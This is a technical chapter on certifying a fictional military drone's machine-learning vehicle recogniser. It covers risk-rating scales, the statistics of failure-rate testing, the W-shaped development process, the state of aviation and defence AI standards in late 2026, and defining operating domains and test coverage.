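Few organisations have the resources to check every program as thoroughly as an autopilot, so they sort systems by risk level. Civil aviation does this with DO-178C, its standard for airborne software, and European space projects use the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS).

| Scale | What sets the level | Levels | What the level decides |
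|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Impact and likelihood of ethical risk, after controls | Minor, moderate, major, severe, critical | Who must approve |
| MIL-STD-882E (software) | Severity, and how much control the software has | Criticality index 1 (highest) to 5 | How much analysis and testing |
| DO-178C | Severity of the failure for the aircraft | A (highest) to E | How demanding the development process is |
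| ECSS | Severity, including loss of the mission, and any back-up | A (highest) to D | How demanding the development process is |

Under JSP 936, minor and moderate risks stay with the command or agency that runs the project. Major risks need department-level oversight, for example from the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers, even if the project is cheap.

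The rating assumes that the controls are in place and work as intended. A team that overrates its controls may therefore get a more junior approver, who is probably less likely to challenge them. The approver should also see the rating without the controls.

The ministry's ethical risk toolkit is in Part 2 of the directive, which is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence AI teams. Outsiders can therefore only estimate a rating. The directive gives no failure rate for any of the five ratings. MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes a system in which teams manage most risks locally and escalate the larger ones, and says the ministry's implementation of responsible AI is at a "formative stage". Two months later, MOD's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record members of its ethics panel urging it to consider how much risk it is willing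 to accept in using AI.

MIL-STD-882E has an ordinary matrix of severity against probability, but the Department of Defense does not let programmes rely on it alone for software, because the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, set out the alternative in steps. An analyst starts from a known hazard, grades the software's control over it, and combines that grade with the severity to find the criticality index. For an error that could kill, the result is as follows.

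| Control category | What the software does | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no chance of safe intervention | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Informs critical decisions, or issues commands that someone must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 |
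| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | 5 |

Index 1 calls for analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing, while index 4 calls for safety testing alone. A programme that does not do this work has to record a risk, from high for index 1 to low for index 4.

No successor has replaced MIL-STD-882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that Change 1, a September 2023 revision, dealt with harm to civilians. They added that a working group had found 62 gaps, and that a version F would follow only if the department decided to keep and revise the standard. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists Change 1 as current, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still cites 882E. A 2023 briefing to NDIA, a US defence-industry association,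 noted that the standard had no guidance on machine learning.

Aviation's best-known reliability target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that this target excluded software faults. For software, regulators rely on a disciplined development process instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that the target is less extreme than it sounds. Across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it leaves about a one in ten chance that a given system will fail catastrophically at least once, and an airliner has many such systems. Bloomfield and Rushby very roughly match DO-178C's levels C and D to one failure in a million and one in a thousand.

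The ECSS standards treat loss of the mission as a critical consequence even when nobody could be hurt. A back-up in hardware, software or procedure can lower the software's criticality category. Military safety targets tend to be looser than civil ones. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to a trade-off between sophisticated technology, which helps protect against an enemy, and simple, conservative designs, which help protect against a system's own faults.

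### Rating the drone twice

The hazard of the wrongly boxed bus is catastrophic on the American severity scale, because people could die. The recogniser therefore belongs in category 3, provided that the army has several independent safeguards. Although it only influences an operator, it does not fit category 4, because that category covers "safety-related" information, and the definitions that Smith quotes apply the term only to the two milder classes of harm. In category 3, the index for this hazard is 2, which requires analysis of requirements, architecture and design, and in-depth safety testing.

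On the British scale, the impact is also very bad, but the likelihood is low when the second source is working. The overall rating could plausibly be "major", in which case the drone would be referred to a department-level committee. The ministry also gives special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force.

The answers differ because the British rating determines who takes responsibility, while the American index determines how much work the engineers do. The two scales also measure different harms. Software that screens job applicants could be rated major in Britain because it might discriminate unfairly, but fall under "no safety impact" in the United States. If the recogniser misses a truck, the flight fails in its purpose, but the miss may rate low on both scales unless someone is hurt as a result. The ECSS emphasis on mission loss would suit reconnaissance better.

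If the brigade drops the second source to save time, the British rating may rise to severe because a wrongful strike becomes more likely. The American control category becomes 2 or even 1, and either gives an index of 1. The extra work this index requires is analysis of the code, which would reveal little here because the network's errors arise from its 40 million weights. The team would do better to spend that effort on more testing than to follow the index literally.

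### How many trials a failure rate needs

A reliability target needs a unit before anyone can test it. Failures per hour suit a system in continuous control, while failures per demand suit one that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown system. For the recogniser, a natural choice is failures per encounter with a vehicle.

The rule of about 3/*p* failure-free trials for 95 per cent confidence comes from choosing the number of trials, *n*, so that a system with failure rate *p* would pass by luck at most one time in 20:

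(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −2.996, which gives the 3. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Demonstrating a limit of one per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. The 95 per cent means that a system worse than the limit would fail the test at least 95 per cent of the time, not that a system that passes has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit.

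If the test plan allows one failure in advance, the number of trials required rises from about 3/*p* to 4.74/*p*, or some 4,740 trials for a target of one failure in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after a failure "astronomical", which is too strong for modest targets. If the team retrains the network to remove the failure, however, it should restart the count because the retrained network is a different one.

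The error budget can reduce the number of trials needed. Testing the whole chain to one wrongful strike in 10,000 takes about 30,000 alerts. Testing each of the two links to one failure in 100 takes 299 alerts that are all correct, plus 299 wrong alerts, all of which the operator and second source stop. This reduction assumes that the links fail independently, and the guaranteed confidence in the combined figure is about 90 per cent rather than 95.

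The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which is seldom true of test flights. Suppose 3,000 encounters come from 30 flights of 100 vehicles each, and vehicles on the same flight share light, weather and camera settings. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of encounters by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number per flight and *r* is the correlation between results within a flight. With *r* at only 0.1, the 3,000 encounters are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, which support a limit of about one in 90 instead of one in 1,000. Adding flights would lower this limit far more than adding vehicles to each flight.

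The sample must also include the conditions the drone will meet, in the proportions it will meet them. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a product's reliability is specific to the environment it is used in, and they knew of no way to infer reliability in one environment from measurements in another. Labelling errors also limit the error rate that the team can demonstrate. If human labellers get one picture in 100 wrong, the team cannot use their labels to show that the recogniser errs only once in 1,000.

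### Where testing runs out

At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined whether better test methods could shorten the 342,000 years of testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than one per billion hours. A single copy of the software that just met this target would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

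Fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs and found that finding the last fault that kept each program from the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also saw diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later repair removes a rarer one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

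Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the target in about 1.3 years. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Computers can replay stored pictures to the recogniser very quickly, but somebody still has to collect and label the independent encounters.

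Later work combines tests with what engineers already know. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, without other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n*. If engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, conservative Bayesian inference lets them expect about 10*n* more hours without failure. Bootstrapping builds confidence in stages. A small first fleet might need confidence for only 100,000 hours in its first year, which takes 10,000 hours of testing, or about six weeks with ten copies. The first year's operating record then supports confidence in the second year, and so on.

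The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping from tests and accumulated experience alone. He accepts it when there is justified prior confidence, though early users still bear more risk.

A simplified calculation shows how much the result depends on that prior confidence. Let *θ* be the probability, before testing, that the system has no faults, and assume the worst about its failure rate if it has any. After *n* trials without a failure, the chance of completing another 10*n* without one is at least 96 per cent if *θ* is 0.95, about 60 per cent if *θ* is 0.5 and about 16 per cent if *θ* is 0.1. When *θ* is 0.95, the test adds only about one percentage point to the engineers' prior confidence.

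The recogniser is known to have faults, because its developers can list pictures that it gets wrong, so *θ* is practically zero and the tenfold gain disappears. The method could help with a simple program that blocks alerts outside a permitted area, because engineers can read and check that program. Bootstrapping also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which an enemy who learns what the recogniser misses will try to prevent. The team therefore has to test the network directly against a modest target, perhaps one error in 100 or 1,000, and rely on the surrounding system for the remaining safety.

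### "At least as good" as a target

An alternative is to compare the new system with whatever it replaces. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "Globally At Least Equivalent" and says it may be appropriate, but only where the existing performance targets are acceptable. French railway engineers have long used a similar rule.

The comparison is fair when both arrangements do the same job under the same conditions and their errors do about the same harm. It should also compare whole teams, so the drone's operator with boxes is compared with the same operator without them. Suppose unaided operators miss 10 per cent of vehicles, and the army wants to show that operators with boxes miss no more than 12 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, and an 80 per cent chance of passing if the two miss rates are equal, the trial needs about 2,800 independent vehicles for each arrangement.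 A trial of this size is feasible, unlike one to demonstrate a one-in-a-billion target.

A machine of modest dependability can be worth accepting if it replaces an error-prone human. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot might reduce risk, partly by operating where human surgeons cannot. But comparing a machine with poor human performance can set the target too low. If exhausted operators at the end of a night shift find 60 per cent of vehicles, a recogniser that helps them find 65 per cent beats the baseline but still leaves 35 per cent undetected. Shorter shifts might have achieved more, so the baseline should be the best practical alternative.

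Equal totals can also hide a change in the type of error. Suppose the old method makes ten errors per 1,000 vehicles: eight missed tanks and two false alarms on civilians. If the new method misses two tanks and raises eight false alarms on civilians, the total is the same, but civilians face four times as many false alarms. The word "globally" allows this trade-off. The team should therefore set a separate "no worse than" limit for each error that matters in law, in addition to the overall comparison.

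If the recogniser lets one crew search ten times as much ground with similar traffic, it will wrongly flag ten times as many civilian vehicles at the same false-alarm rate. The army should therefore compare errors per month as well as errors per vehicle.

The public may not accept an AI system just because it causes fewer deaths than people do. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year on German roads, down from about 3,200, would still be "a disaster" if driverless cars caused them. They conclude that a plausible target for such cars is to be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. A target that high brings back the testing problem that the comparison with human drivers was supposed to avoid. An army might face a similar reaction after one widely reported AI-assisted strike on a bus, however many mistakes its operators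 made without AI.

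## Choosing standards and a development process

The team building the fictional drone now has a risk rating and some targets. It also needs a development process, and a way of recording its work, that an outside approver will accept. For conventional airborne software the choice is easy, because regulators in Europe and the United States both accept DO-178C. Neither aviation nor the military has a finished equivalent for machine learning, so a team starting in December 2026 has to combine general safety standards, drafts and official advice.

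### What a standard can settle

A standard can define terms, set the order of the work and specify the records that show it was done. The records are easy to undervalue. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a project in which language models flew small drones. Its developers ran 937 unit tests on separate parts of the software and a benchmark of ten simulated missions, and they flew real aircraft in netted cages. They say a certification programme would have added a formal breakdown of the requirements, a link from every test to a requirement, and independent checking. Even if all 937 tests are good, an outsider cannot tell without those links which requirements nobody tested.

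No standard can determine whether a particular model is good enough. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing aviation's machine-learning standard, and in their presentation on it, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the performance requirements come from the design of the whole system. If one company's recogniser wrongly flags 2 civilian vehicles in 1,000 and another's flags 20, the companies could both comply fully, provided each met the limit in its own specification.

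Applying older standards to neural networks can also produce records that mean very little. DO-178C requires teams developing more critical software to show how much of the code their tests exercise. In a neural network, every neuron takes some part in every calculation, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The drone's network could reach that figure with one picture of an empty field.

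Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also report a disagreement about how much a good development process proves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft standard, ED-324, focuses on development at the expense of evaluating the deployed model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties including the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the operating domain, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. By contrast, the British Military Aviation Authority's notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), better known as RN 2025/04, treats testing in all foreseeable conditions as infeasible and "no substitute for appropriate development assurance".

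How much to rely on test results and how much on the development process depends on the target error rate. Testing alone can support a limit of one error in 1,000, but for one in a million, much of the confidence has to come from how the team worked. The recogniser's error-rate targets are modest, so confidence in it should come mostly from measured results. The process is needed mainly to show that the test pictures were independent of the training pictures and that the network on the drone is the one the team tested.

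### The W-shaped process, stage by stage

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, working down the left side from requirements to code and up the right side through tests of progressively larger parts. The W-shaped process adds another V before this one, for training the model. The first V takes place on the developers' computers and the second on the hardware that will fly. ED-324 and guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, both include the W-shaped process, and the European Defence Agency suggests it as a possible basis for military software standards.

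The team starts by turning the requirements for the whole drone into requirements for the machine-learning component, describing the component's operating domain and laying out its parts. One requirement might allow at most 2 false alarms per 1,000 civilian vehicles over farmland, and another might allow 200 milliseconds to process each frame. These requirements apply to the network and its supporting code together, because changing how the code resizes an image changes the network's input.

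Next the team plans its data sources, collects and cleans the pictures, and divides them into separate sets for training, comparing candidate networks and final testing. Developers should have no access to the final test set. If they tried 50 networks on it and kept the best, part of that network's score would be luck. EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, requires written criteria for completeness, accuracy and labelling, and enough records to trace any version of the model back to the raw data.

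In model design, developers choose a network architecture and a learning algorithm, then train and compare candidates. They may also have to shrink the chosen model to fit on the drone. At four bytes per weight, the recogniser's 40 million weights take up 160 megabytes. Rounding each weight to one byte, a form of quantisation, cuts that to 40 megabytes. Pruning removes some weights. Either technique can change what the network detects, so developers should apply it before the formal checks.

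The team then checks the component on the development computer. It compares results on the test set with the requirements and examines properties such as robustness and generalisation, the ability to perform well on inputs outside the training data. EASA's guidance calls for a quantified bound on generalisation, but researchers are still working out how to provide one in practice. If the recogniser flags 20 civilian vehicles in 1,000, it fails this check, and the team goes back to the data or the design before programming the drone's own computer.

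A handover document called the model description connects the two Vs. According to *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), it consists of the model's architecture and trained parameters. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) makes clear that it leaves out settings that matter only during training, such as the learning rate. After the handover, the network is a fixed calculation that programmers can implement much like any other.

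For the implementation, engineers decide which processor will run each part. They can write the software under DO-178C and design any special electronics under its hardware counterpart, DO-254. The helicopter project does this for its weight estimator, applying DO-178C to the second V. The finished software has to preserve what the trained model computes, which is difficult because processors can round numbers differently. Suppose the recogniser draws a box whenever a score exceeds 0.5. If a half-hidden truck scores 0.503 on the development computer but 0.498 on the drone's chip, no box appears on the drone, even though the code contains no ordinary programming mistake.

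Checks on the target hardware are meant to catch this. Engineers test the separate items first and then the assembled component. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that only tests of the assembled component can show whether the implementation is faithful to the trained model. The drone's team could replay the same 10,000 frames on both machines, compare the boxes, and correct the implementation if the differences exceed an agreed tolerance. The team should also time the slowest frame. The European Defence Agency warns that the worst-case time is particularly hard to determine on multi-core and graphics processors, where tasks compete for shared resources.

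Development is less orderly in practice than the diagram suggests. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a recurring mismatch between machine learning, which proceeds by repeated trial, and aviation standards, which require finished documents at each gate. A reasonable compromise is to let developers repeat the data and design stages as often as they like, then freeze one version and put only that version through the formal checks. The W-shaped process also assumes that the developer controls the training, which the team behind the language-model drones did not, because it used other companies' models.

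### The main documents in late 2026

Of the main documents that bear on AI, only the two British defence standards are ready to go into a contract as they stand.

| Document | What it provides | Scope | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Standard 00-056 | Requirements for managing safety and making a safety case | UK defence systems | In use |
| Defence Standard 00-055 | Safety requirements for software and programmable electronics | UK defence systems | In use |
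| RN 2025/04 | Advice on training, system design and dealing with the regulator | AI that affects the flight or safety of UK military aircraft | Guidance, in effect since October 2025 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | The W-shaped process, with duties that increase with severity | Aircraft and air traffic systems, up to level C | Draft |
| EASA Concept Paper | Detailed objectives for data, learning and human factors | Civil aviation | Issue 2 in use as guidance; Issue 3 proposed |
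| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Specifications answering the AI Act | Civil aviation | Proposal |
| ECSS-E-HB-40-02 | Advice on machine learning | European space projects | Handbook, with no binding requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | A way to sort AI by how well existing safety standards fit it | All industries | Technical report, with no binding requirements |
| NATO certification standard | A check that projects follow NATO's principles | Allied AI projects | Planned |

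Neither British standard is specific to machine learning. Under 00-056, a contractor must manage safety systematically and argue the result in a safety case. 00-055 covers "programmable elements" and lets civil standards such as DO-178C supply the detail. This flexibility has kept both usable, and the Military Aviation Authority lists them among the existing frameworks that still apply to uncrewed aircraft with onboard AI. But it also leaves someone else to specify the evidence needed about learned behaviour, which is the hard part.

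RN 2025/04 covers AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, so it may not apply to the recogniser, which only draws boxes on an operator's screen. The recogniser comes within scope if the drone starts steering itself to keep a flagged truck in view. In either case, the document's advice to early users is sensible. They should prefer supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, then freeze the model, keep it within a defined operating domain and add safety monitors built by traditional methods. For drones that do not need full certification, the authority scales its scrutiny to the risk to life and recommends early contact. Where no suitable AI standard exists, a team can still argue from basic regulatory principles, supported by trials, analysis and continued monitoring for signs that the system is unsafe.

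Most aviation teams will want ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee responsible for it was formed in 2019. SAE's first ballot on the text ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) should follow by mid-2027. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for neural networks, reports that regulators are expected to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, so following it would count as meeting their rules.

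The first issue will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers must still carry out a hazard analysis, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* supports this limit, reporting that conventional assurance has worked up to level C for a few applications, such as classifying runway signs, but is insufficient above it. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, on which the committee is preparing separate reports. These are large omissions for an army because an enemy will try to deceive or tamper with the recogniser, and the operator is one of the main safeguards against its errors.

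EASA's own proposals go further but are less settled. A conference paper by EASA (2026) divides AI into levels according to the human role. The second issue of the Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under their oversight (Level 2). In June 2026 the agency proposed a third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules) and Level 3 systems that may run with no human present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. A separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation specifications. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to fit these into the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA does not normally regulate military aircraft, so a defence team can use this material but need not comply with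 it.

Approval need not wait for a finished standard. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, and classed it as level D because the pilot makes the decision. The company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process. The company and the FAA then agreed in writing what evidence would satisfy the existing rules for that one function. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* takes a similar approach, using a special condition that draws on EASA's framework to fill a gap in the existing specifications. Military regulators can do the same. Under the British notice, applicants are already told to agree their approach for certified military aircraft through a formal review item.

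ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety (the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly), is useful mainly because it sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are adequate for Class I. Class II needs additional methods as well, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. The recogniser probably belongs in Class II, and saying so early shows the approver that the team knows DO-178C is not enough. A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation in 2025.

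NATO's review board for data and AI began work on its certification standard in early 2023 and hoped to finish within the year. A contract cannot sensibly cite the standard until suppliers can read it.

### The gaps

The European Defence Agency mapped the standards for trustworthy AI and found that most were meant for every sector. Many were unfinished, in nearly every category except governance. Most standardisation work covered only supervised learning, but armed forces also need reinforcement learning and hybrids of learned models and explicit rules. Even well-covered subjects such as terminology needed refinement for military use, for instance to include risks to the mission as well as to safety. The agency found nothing suitable on training with scarce data or approving frequent updates, both of which matter a great deal in defence.

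The map dates from May 2025, so some of its entries are out of date, but the pattern has changed little. EASA now addresses reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, though only in a proposal. The ED-324 committee's contribution on reinforcement learning will be a gap analysis report. The existing guidance also has gaps. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA makes the operating domain central to its approach but gives developers no further guidance on how to define one.

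Of these gaps, the lack of standards for reinforcement learning does not affect the drone, because its recogniser is a supervised model with frozen weights, the kind of AI that standards cover best. The team will struggle more with the shortage of pictures of enemy vehicles and the need to retrain the recogniser whenever the enemy changes its camouflage.

### Civil standards or military ones

In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue for adapting civil technology. They say that carmakers, manufacturers and energy companies have proved many of the relevant methods, often under dependability requirements as demanding as those of defence, and that the remaining task is to work out what to add, test or harden for hostile conditions. They work at fortiss, a Munich research institute that offers services for this kind of transfer, so they have an interest in the conclusion.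 But the European Defence Agency reaches a similar one and recommends starting from EASA's Concept Paper, with changes for military aircraft and weapons.

Cost is another reason to avoid a wholly separate military process. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that disagreement between the American and European civil regulators could by itself make machine learning too expensive to certify. A separate military process would add to the duplication, and it would take a long time to write, judging by the seven years that have gone into ED-324.

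The argument for military standards is that an enemy changes operating conditions on purpose and without notice. Civil aviation can normally assume a stable operating domain, because regulators control flight paths and announce changes well in advance. The European Defence Agency gives the hypothetical example of anti-aircraft batteries that their crews cover with vegetation overnight. A model that has learned to treat vegetation as background may miss them, so the air force has to retrain it before the next day's mission. Repeating every stage of the W-shaped development process could take longer than one night.

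Sofia and colleagues call this problem the "lifecycle paradox": armed forces buy hardware over decades, but the AI models on it may have to change within days or hours. They schedule a demonstration of incremental certification for between 2027 and 2029, so even on an optimistic view, civil methods do not yet offer a way to approve a network overnight.

A civil process with a short military supplement is a better choice than either purely civil standards or a new military standard. The case for civil standards is stronger when building the first version of a system, since a team can fairly easily add a camouflage test to a civil process. The case for military standards is stronger for later changes, because civil aviation has had little reason to write a rule for how much checking a network needs when it is retrained overnight.

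### A set for the drone

The contract for the fictional drone should include Defence Standards 00-056 and 00-055 and the duties in JSP 936. Development should follow the W-shaped process. Until ED-324 is published, the team can take objectives for data and learning from the second issue of EASA's Concept Paper. The paper is 283 pages long, so the team should list the objectives it adopts and give reasons for those it leaves out. It should not claim to comply with ED-324 yet, because the text may still change and only the published version will be official. DO-178C should govern the conventional code, including the program that withholds coordinates until someone logs a second source.

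For the drone's recogniser, it makes more sense to choose DO-178C level C by analogy, and record the reasoning, than to apply the scale literally. The scale measures what a failure does to the aircraft, and a false box does nothing to the drone, so a literal reading would give level E, which carries no requirements, even though the people on the bus below are at risk. Choosing level C relies on the operator and the second source to catch most errors. EASA allows no reduction merely because a machine-learning component is part of a larger system, and the drone's team should be equally strict. It has to show that the two checks are independent of the recogniser and of each other. If the army removed the checks, the danger to civilians would correspond to level A or B, where the aviation bodies have not agreed on any guidance for machine learning.

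The military supplement need only be a few pages long. It should require tests with camouflage and decoys, protection of the training pictures and weights against tampering, and limits on both missed vehicles and false alarms. It should also include a shorter set of checks for overnight retraining, which the approver accepts before the first mission. If a new network fails those checks, the drone flies with the old one or stays on the ground, and the supplement should name the person who decides.

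The team can leave the space handbook and the NATO plan aside. Standards written to support the AI Act become relevant only if the army lends the drone to the flood-rescue agency. The team should contact the Military Aviation Authority before settling the design, because a later decision to use the boxes to steer the aircraft would bring the recogniser within the scope of RN 2025/04.

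## Defining operating conditions and preparing data

The team cannot collect pictures for the drone's recogniser, or decide which test results count, until it has written down the operating domain.

### Writing an operating domain

A usable domain lists the factors that affect performance, a range for each, the conditions outside that range, and what must happen in them. The fictional drone's domain might list five factors, with these invented values.

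| Factor | Inside the domain | Outside it | Response outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Bright sun, dull daylight, dusk, moonlight | Darker than moonlight | Stop drawing boxes and tell the operator |
| Weather | Dry, light rain, mist | Snow, fog, thick smoke | Mark the frame as unusable |
| Terrain | Bare soil, grass, tall crops, orchards, hedgerows | Towns, forest | Switch off at a boundary on the map |
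| Range | Up to 500 m, 500–1,000 m, 1,000–2,000 m | Beyond 2,000 m | Withhold boxes until the drone is closer |
| Concealment | None, tree shade, cut branches, known netting | New netting, decoys | Never treat an empty screen as proof of empty ground |

The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to demonstrate safe behaviour outside the domain, so each response needs its own test. The drone can enforce the first four responses with a light meter, a visibility sensor, a map and a rangefinder, none of which depends on the network. No instrument can detect that a truck is under an unfamiliar net, so the last response is an instruction the operator must always follow.

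The factors also limit one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the example of a car whose smallest turning circle depends on its speed. A truck may be visible to the drone at 2,000 metres in dry air but not in mist, so the domain could limit searches in mist to 1,000 metres.

Experts usually write the domain early in a project, and Christensen and colleagues warn that their lists are often incomplete because some of these relations are almost impossible to define in advance. Their alternative derives the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition *i* gives any new condition *x* a similarity score *αᵢ*(*x*), which is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as

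*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *αᵢ*(*x*))

and *x* is inside the domain if *α*(*x*) reaches a set threshold. The result is repeatable, but it describes where the data came from, which may not be where the army needs to fly. The drone's mostly summer pictures would put January outside the domain even if the campaign began in January. The method also needs factors that are numbers, and types of netting are not. The team should write the domain from the mission first, then use recorded data to find relations it has overlooked.

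The next step is to translate the operating domain into image properties. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) starts from the data a model can encounter, whereas self-driving car makers usually start from driving scenarios. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) follows the draft aviation standard and converts conditions such as mist into ranges of contrast and brightness, with a reason for each conversion. For the drone, distance translates into size in pixels. With the same lens, a truck that is 80 pixels long at 500 metres is 20 pixels long at 2,000 metres.

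### A domain that an opponent can change

Regulators keep the conditions of civil flight fairly stable, while an enemy uses concealment and deception to change those of a military system. Suppose the recogniser misses 2 per cent of vehicles in 19 equally common conditions and 60 per cent in a twentieth, when vehicles are under netting in an orchard at dusk. Its average miss rate is 4.9 per cent, but an enemy who discovers the weak condition will hide every truck that way, raising the miss rate to 60 per cent. For factors that the enemy controls, the limit on the miss rate should therefore apply to the worst condition instead of the average.

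The European Defence Agency's working group calls painting tanks pink to deceive AI "a very remote concern" while machines still lack basic abilities, such as driving across country without satellite navigation. That is reasonable for a self-driving truck, but less so for a recogniser that looks for enemy vehicles, because armies routinely hide their vehicles. The concealment row should include a date and the name of the person who will update it from intelligence reports, since a change in concealment may require retraining.

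### Checking a civil product for military use

The same kind of list helps UK Ministry of Defence staff find the "military delta" in a civilian product. Suppose the army buys a drone that counts traffic on motorways. The team asks the maker for the drone's operating domain, writes the military one beside it, and marks every factor whose range is wider or new. In civilian use, the drone looks straight down from 100 metres at cars and lorries on tarmac, but the army wants it to look sideways across two kilometres of farmland at armoured vehicles whose crews, unlike motorway drivers, are trying to hide.

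The team then tests the product under the marked conditions, ideally changing one factor at a time, and records the new risks. If detection falls from 97 per cent over tarmac to 90 per cent over ploughed land, and to 55 per cent once netting is added, the team knows that netting is the main problem. The directive calls for particular attention to hostile action, which a civilian maker had little reason to plan for. If the maker cannot describe the product's original domain, the purchase should stop, because the risk owner must have enough information about a model's assumptions and known weaknesses before anyone reuses it.

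### Counting the combinations

The fictional drone's factors give 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 720 combinations. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 failure-free trials, so showing it separately for every combination takes 2,995 × 720 = 2,156,400 pictures, nearly 11 times the drone's training collection. The pictures would also have to be independent of one another.

A single set of 2,995 pictures, drawn in the proportions expected in service, would support the same limit, averaged over the whole domain. But it would contain only about four pictures per combination, so the recogniser could fail every time in a rare combination without anyone noticing.

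The team can first remove combinations that cannot occur. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center describe a way to do this in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They group related factors, work out which ones depend on each other, and delete combinations that are provably impossible or harmless. They then divide each remaining range into bins and list the combinations of bins that no test has reached. For a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions, this reduced the space by about 60 per cent. The drone would gain less, because limiting searches in mist to 1,000 metres removes only 80 of its 720 combinations. The method counts a combination as covered after a single test, so full coverage proves only that the team has tested every remaining combination at least once.

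Pairwise coverage needs far fewer pictures because it tests every pair of values, such as dusk with netting, but not every combination of all five factors. Each condition contains ten pairs, so 20 well-chosen conditions can cover all 143 pairs for the drone. At 2,995 pictures per condition, the total is 59,900.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, which is the case for testing factors in pairs. But NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough. It has never seen a failure that involved more than six factors, and it says that testing combinations of four to six has found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

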